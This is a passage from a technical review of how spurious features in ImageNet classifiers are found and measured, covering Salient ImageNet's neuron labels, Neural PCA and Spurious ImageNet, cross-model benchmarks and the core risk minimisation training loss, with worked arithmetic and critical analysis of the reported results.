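$$m_j^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|J_k|}\sum_{x \in J_k} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x),$$

which is the average of the $j$-th class-weighted feature. A neuron with an average activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 has an importance of 1.5, so it outranks a neuron with an average activation of 1 and a weight of 1. Singla and Feizi keep the five highest-ranking neurons for each class.

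By design, the ranking does not depend on whether the network's predictions are correct. An earlier method, Barlow, searched for neurons whose activations were informative about the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi point out that such a search can overlook a spurious feature that leads to correct predictions, such as the hummingbird feeder.

### What the crowd workers saw

To show what a neuron responds to, Singla and Feizi took the five images that activate it most among the images the network assigns to the class. They overlaid each one with the neuron's *neural activation map*, a soft mask showing which pixels activate the neuron. Just before the penultimate layer, the network has a small grid of values for each neuron. The neuron's activation is the average of this grid, and the map is the grid rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged to the size of the image. For example, a grid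 with the values 0, 2, 4 and 8 gives an activation of 3.5 and a map with the values 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A ResNet-50 has a 7 × 7 grid for an image of the usual size, so its maps are coarse.

An activation map sometimes covers two things, such as the cougar and the wires in one of Singla and Feizi's examples. For such cases they added a *feature attack*, a copy of the image whose pixels are changed over 25 steps of gradient ascent to increase the neuron's activation. In the cougar image, the attack amplified the wires, so the neuron responds to wires.

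Along with these pictures, the workers saw the name and definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three ordinary images of the object. They had to say where the highlighted attribute lay and give a reason. Five workers judged each pair of class and neuron. If at least three chose "separate object" or "background", Singla and Feizi labelled the neuron spurious for that class. Otherwise, they labelled it core.

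Workers needed an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 1,000 completed tasks, and short, generic reasons were rejected. Each task paid ten cents, so five answers for each of 5,000 pairs would cost $2,500.

The workers' reasons suggest that they relied almost entirely on the activation maps. They used "highlighted", the study's term for the maps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", its term for the feature attacks, only 29 times. The instructions encouraged this by telling workers to ignore the attacks unless the highlighted region covered several objects.

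### Five thousand labels and a million masks

The first study covered 232 classes, chosen because networks were either very accurate or very inaccurate on them. Singla and colleagues then repeated it for the other 768 classes. Together, the studies labelled 5,000 pairs of class and neuron, of which 4,370 are core and 630 spurious. At least one neuron is spurious in 357 classes, and all five are in 15 classes. (The separate counts for the two studies add up to 4,372 and 628, a small discrepancy that the later paper does not explain.)

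The limit of five neurons probably leaves out many spurious features. In the first study, workers found at least 19 spurious neurons at every rank from one to five, and more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. Singla and Feizi conclude that a thorough search may need to go beyond the fifth neuron.

A label based on five images is useful for training only if it also holds for other images. If a neuron responds to water in the top five images of "drake", its maps should highlight water in other drake images. Singla and Feizi tested this on the 65 training images of each class that activate a given neuron most, about 5% of the class. They showed workers the five of these images that activated the neuron most and the five that activated it least, and asked whether the maps focused on the same attribute. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons, a majority said yes.

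Singla and colleagues extended the range to the top 260 images, about 20% of a class, to build a larger dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M. For each class-neuron pair, they took the five images with the lowest activation among the 260 and ten others at random, then sorted the fifteen by activation into three panels. Workers checked whether the activation maps agreed within each panel and across panels. A majority of workers confirmed 96.48% of the core neurons (4,216 of 4,370), but only 86.83% of the spurious ones (547 of 630).

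The gap probably arises because nearly every picture of a bird shows some of its plumage, while only some show water or a feeder. Images further down the ranking may not contain the spurious feature, in which case the map highlights something else. A training method that relied on the spurious maps would therefore start with about one unreliable neuron in eight.

### Neural PCA

Neuhaus and colleagues analyse each class separately with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For example, if several neurons respond weakly to red plastic, their activations all rise in images with a feeder and stay low in the others. PCA can find the direction formed by this shared variation even if none of the neurons ranks among the top five.

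Let $I_k$ be the set of training images labelled $k$, and let $\bar\psi_k$ be the average of the class-weighted features over these images. The class covariance matrix, without the usual division by the number of images, is

$$C = \sum_{x \in I_k} \big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)^{\top}.$$

Its eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_D$ are the *neural PCA components*. They are at right angles to one another and have length 1, and the eigenvalue of each is proportional to the variance along it. Because they form a complete basis, one can write the centred features of any image as a sum over them:

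$$\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k = \sum_{l=1}^{D} v_l\,\big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\ v_l\big\rangle .$$

Adding up the entries on both sides, which is the same as taking the inner product with $\mathbf{1}$, the vector of ones, gives the contribution of component $l$ to the logit,

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l\rangle\,\big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\ v_l\big\rangle ,$$

and the logit itself becomes

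$$f_k(x) = \bar f_k + \sum_{l=1}^{D} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) ,$$

where $\bar f_k$ is the average logit of class $k$ over the images in $I_k$. This average is a constant, so the contributions $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ account for all the differences between images in the score of class $k$.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the covariance matrix of a class is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.92 & 1.44 \\ 1.44 & 2.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

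Its eigenvectors are $v_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6)$, with eigenvalue 4, and $v_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$, with eigenvalue 1. Take an image whose centred features are $(2, 1)$. Its position along $v_1$ is $2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 2.2$, and the entries of $v_1$ add up to 1.4. Its position along $v_2$ is $2 \times (-0.6) + 1 \times 0.8 = -0.4$, and the entries of $v_2$ add up to 0.2. The contributions are therefore

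$$\alpha_1 = 1.4 \times 2.2 = 3.08, \qquad \alpha_2 = 0.2 \times (-0.4) = -0.08 .$$

They sum to 3, as do the centred features, $2 + 1$. This image scores 3 points above the class average, and nearly all of that comes from the first component.

A component can vary a lot and still matter little to the prediction. The two entries of $v_2$ nearly cancel, so a step along $v_2$ changes the logit one seventh as much as an equal step along $v_1$. The arbitrary sign of an eigenvector does not affect $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, because reversing $v_l$ changes the sign of both factors.

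### Drawing a component on a grey image

To find out what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues look at the training images with the highest $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. They also generate a picture, starting from a uniformly grey image $g$ and changing it to increase the contribution as much as possible:

$$z_l^{(k)} = g + \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30}\ \alpha_l^{(k)}(g + \delta).$$

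A change of length 30, spread evenly over a standard image, shifts each colour value by about 20 of 256 levels. The result would be meaningless noise in a standard network, but in a robust one the second component of "hummingbird" produces a picture of a feeder with no bird.

Starting from a grey image is important for judging harm. A feature attack on a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder strengthens what the photograph already contains, whereas a grey image contains neither bird nor feeder, so anything that appears comes from the network. If only a feeder appears and the network confidently classifies the result as "hummingbird", the feeder is probably enough to trigger the prediction. Neuhaus and colleagues say that the components and the training images could in principle be enough to find spurious features, and that the generated picture mainly helps to judge how harmful they are.

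This test also determines which components a person sees. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues generate pictures for the 128 components with the largest variance and keep the ten components whose pictures the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence. The search increases only $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, not the confidence, so a high confidence shows that the component can produce the prediction on its own.

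A machine-learning researcher then judged the ten components of every class. For each component, he or she saw the generated picture, the five training images with the highest contribution, and heatmaps made with GradCAM, a standard technique for highlighting the pixels that influence a score. To count as spurious, a component had to meet three conditions:

- The generated picture mainly shows something that does not belong to the class.
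- All five training images show that same thing.
- The heatmaps lie mostly off the class object.

Labelling one class took about 45 seconds, and the whole of ImageNet took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and removed the ones the two disagreed about, which left 322 components in 233 classes. The second person reviewed only the marked components, so this check could not find spurious components that the first had missed.

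### How the two procedures compare

Singla and colleagues found almost twice as many spurious features as Neuhaus and colleagues (630 against 322) from half as many candidates (5,000 against 10,000). Most of this difference probably comes from the criteria. Singla and colleagues' crowd workers had to decide only where the highlighted region lay, and three votes out of five were enough. Neuhaus and colleagues were looking for harmful spurious features. They required the feature to appear in an image generated from grey, and both labellers had to agree. Their criteria can therefore exclude a spurious feature that Singla and colleagues would count, such as one that only raises the classifier's confidence somewhat when the object is present.

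Neural PCA nevertheless found features that the neuron ranking had missed. Neuhaus and colleagues picked 100 of their classes for Spurious ImageNet, and Singla and colleagues report no spurious feature for 46 of them. These 46 include hummingbirds (with feeders), koalas (with eucalyptus plants) and freight cars (with graffiti). The crowd workers' instructions included graffiti on a freight car as an example of something that is not part of the object. The workers therefore knew how to classify graffiti, but apparently none of the neurons the ranking selected for them clearly showed it.

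The two groups used different robust networks, which could explain part of the discrepancy. To rule this out, Neuhaus and colleagues computed the five leading components of Singla and Feizi's own network and compared them with its five top neurons. They counted how often two neurons, or two components, shared a photograph among their five most activating images. The three worst classes for the neurons had 28, 24 and 24 shared photographs, and the three worst for the components had 10, 8 and 5. In the class "badger", three of the five neurons had the same five images, so the workers in effect judged one feature three times.

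Neuhaus and colleagues also compared the images using three automatic measures of visual similarity and again found more variety among the components. They caution that these measures are meant for altered versions or near-copies of an image and may mean little for very different ones. This limitation does not apply to the count of repeated photographs.

The class "groom" shows how duplicates can lead to inconsistent labels. Four of its five neurons respond to much the same scene, but the workers labelled three of them spurious and one core. Three of these four votes were split three to two. The components of the same network separate the scene into the bride, the ceiling and its lights, and the trees and bushes.

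All of these comparisons come from Neuhaus and colleagues, who were promoting their own method. They acknowledge that Spurious ImageNet may favour features that only they found, since they built it from their own components. PCA is also designed to produce variety, because its components must be at right angles to one another, whereas two neurons can respond to the same thing.

The neuron ranking has an advantage when a spurious feature contributes consistently across a class. PCA captures variation around the class average $\bar\psi_k$, so if a feature contributed equally to every training image of the class, it would be part of that average and no component would represent it. The neuron ranking would put it near the top. Few features are that constant, but the more regularly a feature accompanies its class, the less variation there is for PCA to capture.

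### Automating the judgement

Both procedures need a person for the final step, which several recent works try to automate with a model. When a feature in a language model responds to certain passages of text, another language model can read them and summarise what they share. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) observes that vision has no equivalent automated process. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) still labelled spurious attributes by hand, following a simplified version of Singla and Feizi's procedure with five randomly chosen images and their heatmaps per class. The researchers also consulted Wikipedia and ChatGPT, but made the decisions themselves.

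Researchers have automated the naming of features more than the decision about which ones are spurious. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to name neurons, including those of a robust ResNet-50. It compares these names with those from DEXTER, a 2025 method, on three classes with strongly spurious features and three with mainly core ones. The core and spurious labels come from Salient ImageNet, which based them on crowd workers' votes.

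Another approach is to write down in advance what belongs to a class. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures how well a ResNet-50's neurons match a list of expected concepts for each of 26 ImageNet classes, so people judge the list instead of the neurons. *SpurLens* (2025) has a language model propose the spurious cues and an object detector find them in images. Human annotators checked the detections for 45 classes and largely agreed with them, but they were checking whether a cue is visible in an image, which is easier to judge than whether it belongs to the object. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a program extracts candidate spurious attributes and annotators edit them.

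*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) goes furthest in replacing human judgement. Its system, Detect, alters images by perturbing one feature channel at a time. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, classifies the change in each image as relevant or irrelevant to the task. Detect then labels the channel as relevant or spurious by majority vote, much as the votes of five workers determine a neuron's label. It uses these labels to build a dataset for fine-tuning the classifier.

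One could apply the same vote to the neurons of a robust classifier, but the judging model may have spurious associations of its own. If it associates feeders with hummingbirds, for example, it might label the feeder as relevant. Singla and colleagues tested 42 networks and found the lowest relative core sensitivity, 0.12 and 0.14, in two transformers from CLIP, a family of models trained on images with captions.

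### Masks and directions

Labelled neurons can provide a training objective with a mask for each image. Singla and colleagues combine the activation maps of a class's core neurons by taking the highest value at each pixel, and treat everything outside the combined mask as non-core. They don't use the spurious maps because these are fewer and less reliable. Because the core mask often misses parts of the object, they also enlarge it for testing by replacing each pixel's value with the highest value in the surrounding 5 × 5 square. Repeating this 15 times extends the mask by up to 30 pixels in every direction.

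The masks for training are rougher. To obtain masks for more than a million images, Singla and colleagues use the maps of all core neurons of the class, even on images where a neuron barely responds. Each map is rescaled to reach 1, so a faint response can produce as strong a mask as a clear one. Workers validated only the top 260 images for each neuron. The 15 classes whose five neurons are all spurious have no core mask, although reliance on spurious features may be worst in these classes. Singla and colleagues' training method, core risk minimisation, uses the masks to add noise or a penalty outside the core region.

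Neural PCA instead provides a direction $v_l$ in feature space and, for each image, a number $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ that measures how much the spurious feature adds to the logit. SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, subtracts this amount when it is positive. Unlike a mask, a direction can separate features that occupy the same pixels. For example, a mask that keeps the side of the freight car also keeps the graffiti on it, but the car and the graffiti can still activate different combinations of neurons.

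A direction is defined in one network's feature space, so correcting another classifier requires first finding a matching direction among that classifier's own features. Masks don't require this step because they apply to the image, regardless of which classifier is trained on it.

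## Whether the same dataset images mislead different classifiers

A spurious feature found inside a robust classifier matters for other classifiers only if they rely on it too. We might expect them to, because most were trained on the same photographs. But they differ in architecture and training method, and some were also trained on other data, any of which could change how much they rely on a cue. The most direct test is to show many classifiers the same photographs of a cue without the object.

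### How Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million pictures, for photographs that classifiers assign to a class even though the class object is absent. For each spurious component, they ranked the pictures by $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$, the amount the component adds to the class logit in their robust ResNet-50. In a first, strict version, they took the top 625 pictures that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept those that did not show the class object and that three ordinary classifiers (a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) also assigned to the class. The number of pictures left ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car". These counts show that many photographs mislead all four classifiers, but they are not agreement rates, because the procedure also removed pictures that contained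 the object.

Spurious ImageNet uses a looser rule. Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 spurious components, each from a different class, and ranked only the pictures that at least two of the four classifiers assigned to that class. Two people then labelled the top-ranked pictures as containing the class object, only the spurious feature, or neither. A picture entered the dataset only if both people labelled it as showing only the spurious feature, and they continued until each class had 75 pictures.

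Under the two-of-four rule, every picture misleads at least two of the four classifiers, so their average spurious prediction rate on the dataset must be at least 50%. The rule does not determine which two are wrong, so two classifiers could label all 75 feeders "hummingbird" while the other two labelled none of them that way. High error rates among these four classifiers are therefore weak evidence that networks share cues. Error rates from networks that had no part in the selection are better evidence. The rule also excludes cues that only the robust network uses, so the dataset cannot show how many of the 322 spurious components also mislead other classifiers.

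*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses a related filter, comparing its models only on ImageNet validation images that they all assign to the same class. This makes the comparison more controlled, but two networks can give an image the same label while relying on different parts of it.

The ranking also puts the robust ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, because it favours the pictures that most strongly activate that network's own spurious components. The network's mAUC of 0.630 could therefore exaggerate its reliance on spurious features. Two results suggest that the exaggeration is limited. The robust ResNet-50 of Singla and Feizi, which was not used to select the pictures, scored 0.651. Neuhaus and colleagues also collected ten pictures for each of three classes without using any model. Their robust network labelled six of the ten pictures of bird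 feeders "hummingbird", eight of the ten pictures of buildings and canals "gondola", and seven of the ten pictures of US flags "flagpole".

For some classes, the robust network does worse than chance. Its AUC for "flagpole" is 0.279, so it usually assigns a higher flagpole probability to an image of a flag without a pole than to a test image of a real flagpole.

### Scores by model and training data

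All the ordinary classifiers that Neuhaus and colleagues tested did better than the two robust ones, but none came close to a perfect score. The researchers compared networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, with networks first trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000. The table gives the mAUC for four architectures. ConvNeXt-L and EfficientNetV2-L are convolutional networks, which build features from neighbouring pixels. ViT-B and DeiT3-S are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information from all of them.

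| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.851 | 0.845 | – |

The larger dataset probably helps because it has classes of its own for some of the cues, among them flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A network that knows the class "bird feeder" has a correct answer for an empty feeder. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k takes that answer away again, and the first three networks lose part of their gain. Other networks behave differently. DeiT3-S did not benefit from the larger dataset at all, and two Swin transformers improved during fine-tuning, from 0.808 to 0.877 and from 0.820 to 0.898. (Neuhaus and colleagues mention Swin among the architectures that get worse, which their own figures contradict.)

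Most of the CLIP-based models were fine-tuned on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Among these, a ConvNeXt-L scored 0.879, a ViT-L 0.912 and the very large EVA-G 0.919, about the same as the networks trained on ImageNet-21k. But more data does not always help. A ResNet-50 also trained on the YFCC-100M photo collection scored 0.804, against 0.851 for one trained only on ImageNet-1k.

### Dataset or model?

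Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set, not the classifier, because every network trained only on ImageNet-1k relies on them heavily. Pre-training supports this, because it changes the data but not the architecture and reduces ConvNeXt-L's distance from a perfect score from 0.197 to 0.090.

However, networks trained on the same data differ by about as much. Among the ordinary classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1k, the distance ranges from 0.252 for a ResNet-101 to 0.118 for VOLO-D5, an attention-based network. Even the ResNet-50 and the ResNet-101, which belong to the same family, differ by 0.103. The dataset makes a cue available, but these differences suggest that the architecture and the training method have a large influence on how much a network relies on it.

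Part of the gap between the AUC and 1 may also be unrelated to the cue. The AUC compares pictures of the cue with ordinary test images, and about 14% of ImageNet's validation images contain objects from several classes, according to labels cited in *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022). If a picture labelled "car wheel" mostly shows a car, a network may reasonably give "car wheel" a low probability, which lowers the network's AUC.

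Wang and colleagues tested the same idea on natural images with 89 networks. They used the spurious neurons from Salient ImageNet to rank the images of each class by *spuriosity*, the average standardised activation of those neurons:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{j \in S_k} \frac{\phi_j(x) - \mu_{jk}}{\sigma_{jk}} .$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of neurons labelled spurious for class $k$, $\phi_j(x)$ is the robust network's activation, and $\mu_{jk}$ and $\sigma_{jk}$ are that activation's mean and standard deviation over the class. For "otter", pictures with rippling water rank high and pictures of otters on land rank low. The *spurious gap* is a network's accuracy on the ten highest-ranking validation images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest.

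Every network had an average gap of between 10 and 30 percentage points over the 357 classes with a known spurious feature. Networks also tended to have large gaps on the same classes. The correlation between two networks' gaps across classes was 0.69 on average, and gaps varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that this bias depends far more on the training data than on how a model learns from it.

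The correlation of 0.69 is good evidence that cues found in one robust network matter to others, but weaker evidence for the broader conclusion. One network's gaps account for about half of the variation in another's (0.69² ≈ 0.48). All the gaps were also measured on the same twenty images per class, so a mislabelled or unusually hard image would shift them together and raise the correlation. With so few images, chance differences between them also add to the variation between classes, but these largely average out in a network's overall gap, which covers 357 classes. Finally, all the networks except the CLIP models were trained on ImageNet, so the experiment varies the training data too little to show how much changing it would matter.

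The same study found that in 15.7% of the classes, networks were less accurate on the images with the strongest cue, even though the object was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was lower by 54.2% on average, because the cue is the body of a car and ImageNet has several classes for cars. Many other cues could mislead networks in this way, since 63.8% of the spurious features are core features of another class.

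### The noise benchmark

Singla and colleagues had earlier applied their noise test to 42 networks, using 226,946 images from 985 classes. Relative core sensitivity averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, which suggests that transformers rely more on spurious features. Singla and colleagues suspect that transformers lack a suitable inductive bias, a built-in preference for some kinds of solution over others.

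Their more detailed results make architecture a doubtful explanation. Transformers and ResNets had similar scores when they had learned their features with DINO or MoCo-v3, two self-supervised methods, which don't use labels. For example, DINO's two transformers scored 0.33 and 0.34, and its ResNet-50 scored 0.34. Singla and colleagues point out that most of the other transformers learned from heavily altered images, and that these alterations may damage the object and so make the network rely more on the object's surroundings. If so, the training recipe explains part of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because CLIP's transformers averaged 0.13 and its ResNets 0.25.

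The fall from 0.44 to 0.38 in adversarially trained ResNets comes entirely from the two networks with stronger training ($\epsilon = 3$), which both scored 0.31. The two with weaker training ($\epsilon = 1$) scored slightly higher on average than their standard counterparts (0.42 and 0.48, against 0.42 and 0.46).

Singla and colleagues also added noise to one spurious region at a time and compared four networks on the same pictures. Noise in one background feature of the class "dung beetle" lowered accuracy by 50.8 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and 52.3 for a CLIP transformer, but by only 13.8 for an ordinary vision transformer and 6.2 for an EfficientNet-B7.

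### Why the two measures rank transformers differently

On Spurious ImageNet, transformers do not look worse than convolutional networks. The five transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k have an average mAUC of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the eighteen ordinary convolutional networks. Neuhaus and colleagues see no clear trend by architecture. The two benchmarks have few networks in common, which may explain part of their disagreement. Their measures also differ in several ways.

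The noise test and Spurious ImageNet can give different results for the same classifier, partly because they measure different things. Suppose an image is labelled "hummingbird" if its score for that class exceeds 3, and that adding noise to a region removes that region's contribution. Network A gets 5 points from the bird and 4 from the feeder, while network B gets 2 from each. Both networks are right when the bird and feeder are visible. Network A stays right when noise covers either one, while network B is wrong in both cases. Each network's core accuracy therefore equals its spurious accuracy, so the noise test shows no preference for the bird in either network. But only network A labels a feeder with no bird "hummingbird", which is the error that Spurious ImageNet measures.

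The normalisation in RCS also matters, because many transformers tolerate noise well. Let $e_C$ be the error rate with noise outside the core region and $e_S$ the error rate with noise on it. When the average accuracy is above one half, the formula for RCS simplifies to

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{e_S - e_C}{e_S + e_C} .$$

For the transformer DeiT-B, the two error rates are 5.38% and 8.39%, which gives an RCS of 0.22. For a ResNet-50, they are 15.53% and 42.41%, which gives 0.46. But even without noise, DeiT-B misclassifies 4.24% of the images and the ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.78%. These errors count towards both $e_C$ and $e_S$, so they increase the denominator of the RCS and leave the numerator unchanged. Counting only the errors that the noise adds makes the difference much smaller, with about 0.57 for DeiT-B and 0.63 for the ResNet-50. The same correction raises a CLIP transformer from 0.14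 to 0.42. The correction is rough because noise outside the object makes some convolutional networks more accurate, but it suggests that errors made even without noise account for a good part of the transformers' low scores.

Without normalisation, the order can reverse. For all 23 background features that Singla and colleagues illustrate, adding noise to the feature reduced the ordinary vision transformer's accuracy less than the ResNet-50's.

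The masks and pictures may also favour different architectures. If a transformer recognises an animal by a part that the robust ResNet-50 used to make the core masks does not use, noise on that part is counted as background noise, and the transformer appears to rely on the background. Spurious ImageNet has the opposite bias because the four classifiers used to select its pictures are all convolutional, so it contains the pictures most likely to mislead convolutional networks.

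CLIP provides a partial check on the effect of noise. The CLIP transformers that came last in the benchmark of Singla and colleagues were zero-shot models, which compare an image with written class names and are not trained on ImageNet's labels. The benchmark's images come from ImageNet's training set, which most of the other networks had already seen, so CLIP also started with more errors. On natural images, Wang and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP did better without the spurious cues than its accuracy with them would predict. Their introduction describes CLIP as the most biased, but their detailed results and the earlier work they cite support the more favourable finding. Both studies rely on the same labelled neurons, so the labels probably don't explain why CLIP does badly in one and well in the other. The noise and the normalisation are more likely causes.

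The measures are more consistent for adversarial training. Networks with strong adversarial training have a low RCS and mAUC, and in the study by Wang and colleagues they do worse than expected on images without the cue.

### Newer vision-language models

The classifiers in these benchmarks date from 2023 or earlier. *SpurLens* used Spurious ImageNet to measure how often vision-language models wrongly said yes when asked whether the class object was in the picture. With the spurious cue present, the rate was 9.5% for Qwen2-VL, 11.0% for Llama-3.2 and 12.5% for LLaVA-1.6. Without it, the rates were between 1.2% and 2.2%. Telling the models to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised the rates to between 15.1% and 24.6%.

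These rates are far below the 71% at which ConvNeXt-L labels handwriting as "quill", but the tasks are not comparable. An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 classes even if none fits, whereas a vision-language model can answer "no".

A second experiment used ordinary ImageNet photographs and the same 100 classes. For each class, the researchers selected 5,000 images without the object, ranked them by how confidently a detector found the cue, and compared the top 50 with the bottom 50. GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported the object in 5.2% of the top-ranked images and 0.2% of the bottom-ranked ones. For Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026, the rates were 18.8% and 1.9%. When the cue was present, the older Qwen2-VL was wrong less often than Qwen3.5 on these photographs (12.1% against 18.8%) but more often on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes (13.5% against 6.8%).

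*SpurLens* acknowledges that these figures cannot be used to rank the models. For each model and class, the method reports the cue with the largest effect among up to 32 candidates. This tends to inflate the effect, and the chosen cue may differ between models for the same class. Four of the five models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

Still, at least one familiar cue also misleads a vision-language model. Bird feeders were the cue that most often made LLaVA report a bird that was not there. Feeders and birds appear together in many photographs outside ImageNet, so training on a different dataset may not remove the association.

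## Losses that penalise reliance on image regions outside the object

If a mask shows which pixels belong to the object, a training loss can discourage a classifier from relying on the rest of the image. Singla and colleagues' core risk minimisation (CoRM) gets these masks from a robust classifier. Older methods get them from people, and their results help to judge CoRM because they use nearly the same losses.

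### Core risk minimisation

For each training image, the robust network's activation maps for the core neurons of the class give a core mask $c$, with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. CoRM adds Gaussian noise where the mask is low, and the classifier must still predict the correct label:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \sigma z \odot (1-c)),\ y\big)\Big].$$

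A pixel with $c = 1$ stays as it is, a pixel with $c = 0$ gets noise of full strength $\sigma$, and a pixel with $c = 0.7$ gets noise of strength $0.3\sigma$. In a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder, the bird stays sharp while the feeder becomes grainy. This should cause a classifier that depends on the feeder to make more mistakes, but should not affect one that depends on the bird.

If an image has no mask, one can set $c = 1$ everywhere. The factor $1-c$ is then zero, so the image gets no noise and the objective is the ordinary average classification loss. Singla and colleagues wanted this property because context is sometimes the only evidence available, as in their matchstick photograph. However, the 15 classes without any core neuron would then get only ordinary training.

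Two settings control how much context the classifier can use. The noise strength $\sigma$ determines how much the noise corrupts the surroundings, and enlarging the mask protects a margin around the object from the noise. A wider margin also protects spurious features that touch the object, such as the feeder a bird is sitting on. Singla and colleagues did not enlarge the masks for training.

### Turning the objective into a training procedure

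The inner expectation averages over every possible noise pattern, so nobody can compute it exactly. Singla and colleagues estimate it using one random pattern, drawn afresh each time the network processes an image. This makes the gradient noisy but correct on average.

In practice, networks trained this way overfit to the noise and lose accuracy on clean images. Singla and colleagues therefore withhold the noise from randomly selected batches, for example with probability 0.5. With that probability, the average loss for an image is

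$$\tfrac12\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \tfrac12\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x + \sigma z \odot (1-c)), y\big).$$

Half of the training is then ordinary, and in that half the feeder is as useful as ever.

Their other technique, *saliency regularisation*, adds a penalty on the input gradient of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sal}} = \big\|(1-c) \odot \nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big\|^2 .$$

Each entry of the input gradient measures how fast the loss changes as one pixel value changes. Multiplying by $1-c$ keeps only the entries outside the object, so the penalty is large when small changes to the background would change the loss. The penalty is easy to combine with noise, because the noise alters the image before the network processes it and the penalty uses the gradient computed afterwards.

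The penalty has a weakness that follows from the formula for the gradient. For the usual cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_k \big(p_k(x) - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\big)\,\nabla_x f_k(x),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. With two classes, this is $-(1-p_y)$ times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the squared penalty is only 1/10,000 of the squared gradient of that difference. A classifier that is certain of "hummingbird" because of the feeder therefore pays almost nothing. The penalty mainly affects images about which the classifier is unsure.

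### The ResNet-50 experiment

Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 1,054,221 images from Salient ImageNet-1M and tested them on the dataset's separate test images. The table gives averages over four trials. The paper does not define the ± values.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% ± 0.67 | 52.02% ± 1.95 | 12.12% ± 1.75 | 0.624 ± 0.035 |
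| Noise outside the object | 73.74% ± 0.69 | 59.23% ± 6.36 | 11.49% ± 5.67 | 0.692 ± 0.102 |
| Saliency penalty | 75.06% ± 0.11 | 54.37% ± 1.66 | 12.37% ± 2.39 | 0.633 ± 0.053 |
| Noise and saliency penalty | 74.95% ± 0.19 | 63.86% ± 2.92 | 8.97% ± 2.95 | 0.759 ± 0.063 |

The combination raises core accuracy by 11.84 percentage points, several times the ± values, without lowering clean accuracy. The evidence that it reduces spurious accuracy (accuracy with noise on the object) is weaker, because the drop of 3.15 points is about as large as the ± value of 2.95. Noise alone raises core accuracy by 7.21 points, but the size of this effect is uncertain because the results vary widely between trials.

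The saliency penalty alone raises core accuracy by only 2.35 points, does not lower spurious accuracy, and leaves relative core sensitivity almost unchanged. It may still be useful alongside the noise, since the combination has the best core accuracy and its results vary less between trials than those of noise alone.

### How far the result can be trusted

Core accuracy measures how accurately a classifier labels images with Gaussian noise outside the object, and CoRM trains the classifier on that same task. A network could learn to ignore the background when it is noisy but still use it when it is clean. The noise term does not discourage this, and the ordinary half of training would reward it. Of the measures in the table, only spurious accuracy tests the classifier on images with a clean background and a corrupted object, and the improvement on that measure is uncertain.

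Gaussian noise is also a poor way to hide a large object. It changes each pixel independently, so the changes cancel out over an area. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and colour values from 0 to 1, the noise typically shifts a single value by about 64 of 256 levels, but it typically shifts the average colour of a 60 × 60 pixel feeder by only $0.25/\sqrt{3600} \approx 0.004$, or about one level. A network that averages over the region can still detect a large red object there.

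Another problem is that the same robust network supplies the masks for training and testing, so an error shared by both sets of masks can't show up in the results. (The test masks are larger, but they start from the same activation maps.) If the core mask for "freight car" covers graffiti on the side of the car, the training noise never damages the graffiti, and reliance on it is counted in testing as reliance on the object.

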